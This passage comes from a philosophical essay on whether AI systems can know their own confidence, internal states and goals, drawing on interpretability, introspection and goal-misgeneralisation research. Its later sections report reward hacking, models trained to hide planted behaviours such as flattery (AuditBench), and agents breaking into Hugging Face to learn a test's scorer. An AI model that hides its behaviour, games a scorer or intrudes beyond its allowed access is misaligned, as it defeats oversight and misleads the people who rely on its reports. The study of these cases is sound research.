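The figures are for questions of average difficulty and follow from the curve's midpoint and slope. If a machine recorded itself as ready to answer whenever its probability was above 0.77, it would be wrong more than a quarter of the time even when the probability was 0.97. The overheating flag was almost never wrong far from its threshold, but no probability is far enough from 0.77 for the readiness record to be that reliable. The spread arose because different questions with the same computed probability led to different decisions. Random sampling does not explain it, because the program always chose the highest-scoring token.

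The computed probability still predicted GPT-4o's decisions much better than the difficulty of the question did. Kumaran and colleagues also changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B in a direction associated with high or low confidence. The model withheld an answer 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% of the time under the strongest push towards high confidence. Changes in the computed probabilities of the options accounted for about two-thirds of the effect. The computed probability is therefore a reasonable proxy for readiness to act, but the gap between them is large enough to produce a margin for error.

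A defender could define confidence by a better number: how much more probable "answer" is than "withhold" when a model decides between them. If the program always takes the more probable option, this lead determines what it will do. Confidence defined this way would be luminous and would perfectly predict that decision. But the lead is specific to one decision, with one set of stakes and one wording. Relying on an answer normally also involves what one would do with it if the stakes were higher or if it mattered to some other plan, and the lead does not determine that.

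The machine's confidence could instead be defined as the confidence it states. The machine could then never be wrong about its own confidence. Srinivasan describes a similar view of human self-knowledge as involving no cognitive achievement. This definition would also make GPT-5-mini 67% confident in answers that it submits at almost any risk.

It is also possible that none of the three candidates stands for anything further. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have them, the methods for measuring them may not track the truth. If there is no such further state, the computed probability has no margin for error because there is nothing for it to misrepresent. The machine would then know that probability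 exactly, but this would not show that it knew how confident it was.

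## What exact weights and activations do not tell

A language model stores far more than the probability of its answer. It has weights, which stay fixed while it runs, and activations, the intermediate results it calculates for each input. A developer can save all of these numbers and read any one of them exactly. How much that helps depends on the question:

- **What is stored here?** A lookup answers this.
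- **What comes out for this input?** One run of the network answers this.
- **What holds for all inputs?** This may take a search through more inputs than any computer could try.

### One unit and a billion inputs

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the results and a fixed number called the bias. It outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative.

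Consider a unit with 30 inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs

max(0, matches − 29),

where "matches" is the number of inputs that agree with a fixed pattern of 30 bits. The output is 1 if all 30 agree and 0 otherwise, so the unit fires on exactly one of 2<sup>30</sup> inputs, or about 1.07 billion.

Testing is a poor way to find that input, since a million random trials have only about a one in a thousand chance of including it. Reading the weights works much better. Each weight is 1 where the pattern has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0, and the bias is the number of 0s in the pattern minus 29. Anyone who reads these 31 numbers can write down the input that makes the unit fire and be sure that no other input does.

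### A network that encodes a puzzle

Suppose a host has 300 possible guests and 1,200 rules, each of which requires at least one of three options. One rule might be "invite Ann, invite Bob, or leave out Carol". The host wants to know whether any guest list satisfies every rule.

A network can encode this puzzle with one input per guest, which is 1 if the guest is on the list and 0 if not, and two layers of units:

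1. For each rule, a unit outputs max(0, 1 − k), where k is the number of the rule's options that the list satisfies. The output is 1 if the list breaks the rule and 0 if it does not.
2. A final unit outputs max(0, 1 − b), where b is the number of broken rules. It fires only if the list breaks none.

This network has 1,201 units, and its weights are as easy to read as before. The unit for the rule about Ann, Bob and Carol has a weight of −1 for Ann, −1 for Bob, 1 for Carol and 0 for everyone else. One run shows whether a particular list works. But finding out whether the final unit fires for any list requires solving the puzzle, and there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible lists.

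Puzzles of this kind are NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that seem equally hard. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete too.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many networks are easier. A ReLU either passes on its total or outputs 0. If we fix which of the two each unit does, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which standard methods handle well. But a network with 300 units has 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. Katz and colleagues' method starts without fixing what any unit does. It allows units to break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and divides the problem into two cases only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex*, a 2026 paper that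 builds on the method, notes that the method can often avoid such divisions.

Katz and colleagues tried their verification tool on 45 neural networks of 300 units each, from an early prototype of a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. They proved, for example, that a network would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one layer of 10 to 20 units. The proofs treat the network's numbers as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so a property that holds only narrowly could still fail on the hardware.

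### Why Rice's theorem does not apply

A stronger result applies to programs in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it outputs 1 on some input. The proof relies on the fact that some programs run for ever. An algorithm that decided such a property could also be used to decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing had shown no algorithm can do.

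A network with a fixed number of layers always stops. If its inputs are also digital and limited in length, there are finitely many of them, so an algorithm can answer any question about its outputs by trying every input. In practice, a language model limited to texts of 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible inputs, which is too many for any computer to try. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again if the model can keep writing notes to an unlimited store and reading them back, because the combined system can then behave like an arbitrary program.

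### Knowing what follows from the weights

Suppose a machine stores the guest-list network and considers whether the final unit ever fires. The answer depends only on the machine's own memory, so in an interpreted system the machine would count as knowing it, just as it counted as knowing the last digit of a huge number's smallest prime factor. But it would lack algorithmic knowledge of the answer until it completed the search.

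Williamson's notion of being in a position to know seems closer to algorithmic knowledge, because it requires that no obstacle stand between the subject and knowing. A search that could outlast the universe looks like an obstacle. For example, a chess player who knows all the rules is not in a position to know whether White can force a win, even though the rules determine the answer.

A student who needs an hour to follow a proof may well be in a position to know its conclusion before she starts, since working things out is a normal way to come to know them and she can finish the proof. A machine, however, can do all the computation it is able to do and still not have worked out what follows from its weights. There is no sharp line between a computation that takes an hour and one that takes the age of the universe, so whether a machine is in a position to know what follows from its weights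 may itself be a matter of degree.

This failure of luminosity does not depend on a margin for error. Once the machine finds a list that satisfies every rule, it knows that the final unit can fire, even if one more rule would have made the puzzle impossible. Until then, it may be unable to tell whether the unit can fire, however many solutions there are.

Safety, as defined so far, doesn't explain the failure either. If the final unit never fires, it also never fires in any close case with the same weights, so a machine that simply guessed "never" would have a belief that could not easily have been false. The usual repair is to require that the same method could not easily have given a false answer to a similar question, which rules out guessing but not an exhaustive search.

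### A processor with every wire recorded

Whether a unit ever fires is at least a precise question. People who read a network's weights and activations often want to know how the network works, and it is less clear what would count as an answer.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete data would be enough to understand a processor. They studied the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors used in early home computers. Using a simulation based on photographs of the chip, they recorded the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor while the simulated chip ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. This produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They then applied standard neuroscience methods to the data and compared the results with what engineers already know about the chip.

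One method was to remove a transistor and see whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, and are not specific to any game, but a researcher using this method could wrongly conclude that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

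Another method sorted the transistors into types by their connections. It found one group that controls how three of the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip, which is real structure. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording say the analysis was far from explaining how the processor works.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" accepts that detailed data about a chip can be useful, since the wiring diagram made the simulation possible. It also suggests that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a game. Engineers understand the chip because people designed it in terms of registers, adders and instructions. Nobody designed the individual units of a trained network, so we have no similar description to check an analysis against.

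### More than one explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithms that trained networks use. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can meet the field's own standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1.

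There can be competing explanations of how a network computes XOR. It might check whether at least one input bit is 1 and whether both are, then combine the results. It might instead check whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is. Both methods give the same output for all four inputs, but their intermediate steps differ.

Méloux and colleagues tested two ways of explaining how a network computes XOR. First, they looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then for logical steps that match the activations in each part. Many parts computed XOR perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. Second, they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for units that correspond to its intermediate steps. An algorithm passed only if changing one of its steps always produced the same output as making the matching change to the units. They tried only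 two algorithms, and both passed, each in several places in the network.

These results do not depend on noise or missing data. The network was small enough to search completely, and four runs establish what it does on every input. The three questions about stored values, single outputs and all outputs had exact answers, but the choice between explanations was still open.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides similar evidence from language models, though only small ones. The evidence concerns a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", the intermediate step in the riddle. For each of a set of two-step questions, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model answers only the first step.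 Across three models, this made the intermediate step score higher than the correct answer in 28 of 32 cases, compared with none when random neurons were used.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change which answer scored higher, so the answer in those cases did not depend on one particular set of neurons. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the scores and did not check what the models would write.

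A test on questions about capital cities resembles the case of the Donkey Kong transistor. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, whereas zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The model needed the selected neurons, but they carried no detectable information about the particular city. Their activations were nearly the same whatever the question, and when Yavuz replaced them with activations from questions about other capitals, the lead barely changed.

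One response to competing explanations is to accept any that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. On that view, there may be no fact to know about which algorithm the XOR network uses. If there is such a fact, identifying it requires a further standard. Until someone supplies one, the condition "this network is using the first algorithm" is too unclear for us to ask whether it is luminous.

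The same problem arises at a higher level, when we explain a system in terms of beliefs and desires. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability should aim to discover a system's attitudes to propositions, such as a belief that it is hot outside. He proposes "thought logging" as a central challenge: building systems that record all of an AI's relevant beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence over time. Turning a complete log of activations into a thought log would require a rule for which numbers amount to which attitude, and reading the activations more accurately does not provide one.

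### Who has the readout

So far the reader has been an analyst with access to the files. A machine's self-knowledge depends on what the machine itself can read:

| Reader | Weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Outside analyst | Any value in the file | Any value from a recorded run |
| Model with tools | Any value in the file, if someone gives it access | Any value from an earlier or separate run |
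| Model in ordinary operation | None | Only what affects its later calculations |

A model that can open files and run code could study its own weights much as an analyst would, and a search would take it just as long. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would have 54 gigabytes to read, so it would have to rely on programs that summarise them. It would also have to know that the file contained its own weights and not those of another version. Otherwise it could learn everything in the file without realising that any of it was about itself. A log of its activations would always describe an earlier moment, because reading the log produces new activations.

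A model's weights determine how each layer changes the activations, but in ordinary operation no step copies a weight into the activations as a number that the model could report. Similarly, the counting machine's wiring makes its cell match the counter, but the machine has no record of the wiring.

Activations are different, because later layers use the results of earlier ones. Information about an activation could therefore reach the model's answer to a question about itself, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

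### Injected concepts

Asking a model what it is thinking is not much of a test, because models learn from human writing how people describe their thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the activations directly to see whether the answers would follow. The experiments, at the AI company Anthropic, used its Claude models and had four steps:

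1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference represented the concept.
2. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one.
3. He added the concept's activations at a chosen layer and strength, or added nothing.
4. A second model judged the reply. It counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept.

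Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement. Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited the model to name any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming a detection. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

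Most injections therefore led to what we earlier called missed readings, in which the concept was present and the model considered the question but did not report the concept correctly. This shows that having an injected concept is not luminous to the model, unless some of the failures were only failures to say what it had detected. Its positive reports are more reliable. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which suggests a false-alarm rate of at most about 3%, so a correct report could still amount to knowledge.

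A report of detecting nothing is much weaker evidence. According to the prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses the same task, half of the trials will contain an injection. If a model detected 20% of the injections in such a series and never raised a false alarm, 44% of the trials in which it reported no injection would still contain one.

Part of the failure looks like a margin for error. Opus 4.1 typically missed weak injections, so a concept that slowly grew stronger would be present for some time before the model could report it. But it also missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others. At very high strengths, it tended to talk about the concept without recognising that anyone had injected it.

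Another experiment shows that a report can depend on the right activations and still be false. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model replied that the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional, even though Lindsey had inserted it.

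Lindsey stresses that injection is an unnatural situation and that the mechanism behind the successes may be narrow. He also had no way to check the details the models added about how the injected thought felt. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

### What a model can report and what it uses

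In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later Anthropic study, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the activations that a model can put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activations affects the chance that the model will produce that token, now or later in the text. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to find the direction of change that most favours each token. They call the method the Jacobian lens and the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

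The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but the model's reports depend heavily on it. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations representing each concept into a part inside the J-space, with 6% to 7% of the variation, and a remainder. They then replaced one part with the corresponding part for a different concept, at equal strength. Replacing the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when they also kept the change from spreading into the J-space.

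An analyst can read the remainder as exactly as any other activation. It hardly affects what the model reports, but it can affect what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but when asked to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. A model can thus use one representation to act and another to report, and the two can conflict.

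A test with line lengths is more favourable to self-knowledge. To break lines in the right place, a model has to track how many characters it has written. While the model was only continuing a text, this count did not appear in the J-space, and changing the J-space did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, the count appeared there and the model usually answered correctly. The model resembles the person absorbed in a film who would know she felt cold if she considered the question. It may therefore be in a position to know something that is missing from the J-space, provided that asking brings it in.

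Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, to comment on it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they welcomed the results but noted earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. A model may correctly report an intermediate result and still be wrong about the process that produced it.

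The philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept in the same commentary that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these representations form a single system. The lens selects directions for their effect on future words, so it is less surprising that those directions have wide effects, and the effects might come from unrelated mechanisms.

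Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B and found the central claim convincing. But in his part of the commentary, he calls the lens an approximation and expects it to miss some concepts and indicate others that are absent. One reason is that it has directions only for single tokens, while many concepts take several tokens to express.

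When Gurnee and colleagues replaced one country with another in the J-space, the model's answers about capitals and languages usually changed to match, but the same method worked poorly for number words. The model may do calculations with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent small numbers in directions that the lens does not capture. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell which, even though they had exact copies of all the activations.

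## Whether a written objective is the goal a system pursues

A program can read its own goal most easily when a programmer has written the goal into its code. A planner, which compares possible courses of action and picks the best, can store a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. It can print this function exactly. If its goal is whatever the function ranks highest, the planner can always know its goal. But its effective goal, the outcome that best explains and predicts what it does across situations, may differ from the one written in its code.

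### A planner that can print its objective

A hypothetical robot always starts in cell 3 of a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10 from left to right. Its utility function gives 10 for finishing in cell 10, 3 for finishing in cell 0, and nothing for finishing anywhere else. Before each move, the robot checks every sequence of up to d moves, picks one that ends in the most valuable cell it can reach, and makes its first move.

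If d is 7, the robot finds the route to cell 10 and follows it. If d is 3, no sequence reaches cell 10 and the best one reaches cell 0, so the robot goes left to cell 0 every time and stays there. Raising the value of cell 10 to a million would not change the route it takes when d is 3.

A wrong model of the world can have the same effect. Suppose d is 7, but the motors are wired backwards and the robot tracks its position by counting its own commands. It issues seven commands to move right. It actually moves three cells to the left and then pushes against the wall, while its count puts it in cell 10.

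| Search depth | Motors | Cell the function ranks highest | Cell the robot plans to reach | Cell where it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | correct | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | correct | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | reversed | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The robot with the short search could discover the mismatch by itself by running its planner in simulation. Its utility function, search depth and map are all in its memory, so it would correctly predict that it would finish in cell 0. The robot with reversed motors could not discover its mismatch by itself, because its simulation would contain the same mistake about the motors.

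It is less clear that the robot with the short search has cell 0 as its goal. If cell 5 were the most valuable instead of cell 10, the robot would go to cell 5. Across many corridors, the best prediction is that it goes to the most valuable cell within three moves, and this prediction depends on both the written function and the search depth. In the original corridor alone, "it goes to cell 0" predicts its behaviour equally well and is simpler. The effective goal therefore depends on which situations we consider.

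### An objective outside the agent

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores an agent's behaviour, and the training program adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function is part of the training program, so deleting it after training would not change what the agent does. The weights need not represent the reward function.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall.

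Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue a different goal.

An agent that ignores coins still runs into some of them. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that chose randomly among moves such as moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

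The agent's goal might have been to reach the end wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic's estimates are stored numbers, so a machine could read them exactly. If this agent used them to work out its own goal, it would conclude that it was trying to reach the wall, but it would then run straight through the wall.

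### How a wrong goal survives training

Training cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training environment is ambiguous between two goals, the agent may learn the wrong one.

A system can keep a wrong goal through training even if some training levels distinguish it from the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, but in a proportion α of the levels it is somewhere else. Suppose scores in each level range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of the unusual levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If α is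 0.01 and training accepts any mouse whose average score is within 0.01 of the best, it may accept this one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if an adversary chooses the levels where the mouse falls furthest short and training makes that shortfall nearly as small as possible. In their experiments, existing methods based on this idea were more reliable than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

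More varied levels also help. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to collect them wherever they were.

Language models can learn a wrong goal in a similar way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. The models learned to choose by position instead of correctness, and their written reasoning no longer matched the answers they selected. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. They apparently did so to find out how the test's scoring program worked, according to findings by the evaluation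 organisation METR, reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### Models that do not admit what they do

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can answer questions about its goals, but these self-ascriptions need not match its behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from documents that described the behaviour.

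At first, the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which Sheshadri and colleagues take as evidence that the models were aware of it. The researchers then trained them not to admit it. After this training the models admitted it much less often, but all of them still showed their hidden behaviour more than the original Llama did.

An automated investigator, run by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then had ten guesses at what each model was hiding. When it could only talk to the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by generating many different pieces of text for the model to continue. Another tool had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, a technique that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. With a variety of prompts, it raised the rate to 53.2%. Tools that read or changed the model's activations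 did less well, and one that pushed the activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%.

The models may have been aware of the behaviour they did not report, because they had learned to conceal it. The researchers had also planted the behaviours, so the experiment does not show how well models can report goals that arise by themselves. But it does show that training can change a model's reports about its behaviour while leaving the behaviour largely in place. These models have no mechanism like the counting machine's copying circuit to keep the reports and the behaviour in agreement.

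### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

A system could infer its goal from its behaviour instead of from its own reports. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

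Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Observing an optimal agent in more environments can remove much of the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a more serious problem with agents that may not be optimal. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer who knows neither has at least three ways to explain why the corridor robot goes to cell 0:

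- It is good at planning, and cell 0 has the highest reward.
- It looks only three moves ahead, and cell 10 has the highest reward.
- It always chooses the worst plan, and cell 0 has the lowest reward.

Tests in other corridors could rule out the short search, but no amount of observation can distinguish a good planner from one that always chooses the worst plan for the opposite reward function, because the two behave identically everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner.

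Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, reversing both the planner and the reward function makes that program only slightly longer. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as a planner that ignores its reward function and produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about the planner or the reward that do not come from the observations.

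The corridor robot does not have to rely on observing itself, because its code keeps the planner and the utility function separate. A trained network has no such labelled parts, and we may not be able to work out from its exact weights how to divide it into a planner and a utility function.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Instead of asking which goal a system really has, one can measure how well a given goal predicts its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base such a measure on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict it. They do not assume that the system is good at achieving the goal. For each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, and then use whichever of these predicts the system best. The score for a single decision is the average of

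log p − log(1/n),

where p is the probability that the prediction gave to the action the system took, and n is the number of possible actions. The second term is what random guessing would score.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction, which gives that direction a probability of 0.8, has an average log score of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50 with natural logarithms. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 averages −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always goes away from it, because the measure treats reliable avoidance as equally strong evidence.

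MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score depends on which variables one measures. A language model, for example, can get the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the text it produces. The score also depends on the situations the system encounters. Two agents that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them into different parts of the environment.

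*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (R − R<sub>0</sub>) / (R<sub>c</sub> − R<sub>0</sub>).

Here R is the agent's average score, R<sub>0</sub> is the score of an agent that makes no use of its abilities, and R<sub>c</sub> is the score it would get by using them fully. If we count search depth as an ability, the corridor robot has a goal-directedness of 1 towards its written objective, because cell 0 is the best it can do with a three-move search, even though the objective ranks another cell higher. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability, and combines tests of behaviour with tests of what the agent represents internally.

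Langosco and colleagues used a different test to distinguish agents pursuing the wrong goal from incompetent ones. In a simulated grid, they compared how well each path fitted a range of possible goals and a range of simple fixed rules. Paths to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, the same as paths to the real goal. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere.

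### From the coin to the right, one checkpoint at a time

Williamson's argument needs a series of cases in which the goal changes gradually. Suppose an agent starts out collecting coins wherever they are, and further training turns it into one that just goes right. During training, researchers save thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's weights. They test each one on levels where the coin is out of the way, so that the agent cannot get it by accident. The first checkpoint goes for the coin in 98% of these levels and the last in 2%, and the proportion falls by 0.01 percentage points at each of the 9,600 steps between them. The agent also has an extra output that reports its goal.

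The four claims about the slow morning then have close counterparts:

- Luminosity: if the agent's effective goal is the coin at a checkpoint, it knows at that checkpoint that its goal is the coin.
- Margin: if it knows at one checkpoint that its goal is the coin, its goal is still the coin at the next.
- First checkpoint: its goal is the coin.
- Last checkpoint: its goal is not the coin.

These claims cannot all be true, for the same reason as before. But the argument assumes that the change is gradual and that the agent's reports do not reflect every small step, and both assumptions need evidence for a trained agent.

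During training, a system's behaviour can stay much the same for long periods and then change abruptly. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, where they trained a simulated mouse on a grid with cheese that was sometimes fixed in the top-left corner and sometimes placed anywhere. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight for the cheese.

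These runs went from the corner to the cheese, but one could read the checkpoints in reverse, since the argument only requires neighbouring cases to be close. Even where the behaviour changed abruptly, checkpoints saved often enough should catch some behaviour in between, because the probability of each move depends continuously on the weights and training changes the weights in small steps. The behaviour passes through this middle range quickly, like the voltage on a wire, but training has no equivalent of a chip's clock, so a developer could stop it halfway between two goals.

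Some agents do not consistently pursue one goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests with two objects present, using agents trained to pursue one object, or first one object and then another. It presents the results as a distribution of preferences, since an agent need not always choose the same object. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* reports that models that chose answers by position recovered unevenly after further training on unbiased questions.

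Margin also requires that the agent's reports lag behind its goal, or at least that they could in a close case. If the report always changed at the same checkpoint as the goal, the agent would be like the Henrietta who jumps. The CoinRun agent gives some reason to doubt that the two would always change together, since even its critic and its choice of moves favoured different things. Better evidence would come from asking successive checkpoints of a language model about its goal while measuring what it does.

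The doubt about whether models with different weights are the same subject is weaker here, because it is natural to treat the checkpoints during training as one agent at different times.

### Whether the goal has a boundary

The argument also assumes that there is a last checkpoint at which the goal is the coin, which someone who identifies the goal with the coded objective can deny. The training program rewards the agent for getting the coin throughout the series, so on this view the coin is its goal even when it runs past every coin. Because the goal never changes, Williamson's argument does not apply. But the goal is still not luminous, because the reward function is outside the agent and the agent may contain no record of it. The view avoids this problem for the corridor robot, which can read its own utility function, but the robot cannot work out from that function where it will go.

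If an agent's goal is whatever best predicts its behaviour, there is a clear boundary between having one goal and having another. On the test levels, "it goes for the coin" is a better prediction than "it goes right" if the agent goes for the coin more than half the time, and a worse one if it does so less than half the time. Elliott and colleagues' grid has only 14,520 possible states, so a program could calculate what the mouse is likely to do in each. In such a small world, an agent's goal could be an exactly computable condition with no margin for error, like the mean of the 1,000 registers.

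CoinRun has far too many possible levels for the agent to test itself on all of them, so it would have to use a sample. If it goes for the coin in 52% of all levels, a random sample of 101 would give the wrong answer about 34% of the time. With 10,001 levels, this would fall to about 3 in 100,000. As with the temperature sensor, a larger sample narrows the margin but doesn't remove it.

The agent would also need to know which levels count. Suppose it goes for the coin in 90% of levels where the coin is nearby and 20% of levels where it is far away. If the coin is nearby in half of the levels, the agent goes for it 55% of the time, and its goal is the coin. If the coin is nearby in only 40% of levels, the figure is 48%, and its goal is to go right. A researcher can make the question precise by choosing a mix of levels, but the agent's weights do not determine which mix is right.

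In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A mouse that goes towards some cheese might be trying to eat that piece, eat any cheese or avoid hunger, and its behaviour may fit all three goals. On their view, a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a particular model fits the system. One could go further and say that an agent that goes for the coin about half the time has no definite goal, so there is nothing about its goal that it fails to know.

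Williamson would reject this reply because he thinks that even vague conditions have sharp boundaries, although we cannot know where they are. The argument also applies again to the condition "the coin is definitely the agent's goal" if there is a last checkpoint at which that condition holds. Similarly, a circuit that can output "unclear" has a new boundary at each end of the unclear range. To avoid this, a defender of luminosity would have to say that there is also no fact about where the definite cases end.

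Even if that is right, luminosity requires the agent to know its goal in every definite case, and the original CoinRun agent does not. It passed through the permeable wall every time it reached it, but it had no output that reported a goal, and its value estimates indicated the wall as the goal.

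## Whether a system can know what it is able to do

The CoinRun agent skilfully pursued the wrong goal, and it would have needed the same skill to pursue the right one. A machine might know about both its abilities and its goals. Knowing its abilities is difficult because a claim to be able to do something covers attempts the machine has not yet made.

### What a claim of competence predicts

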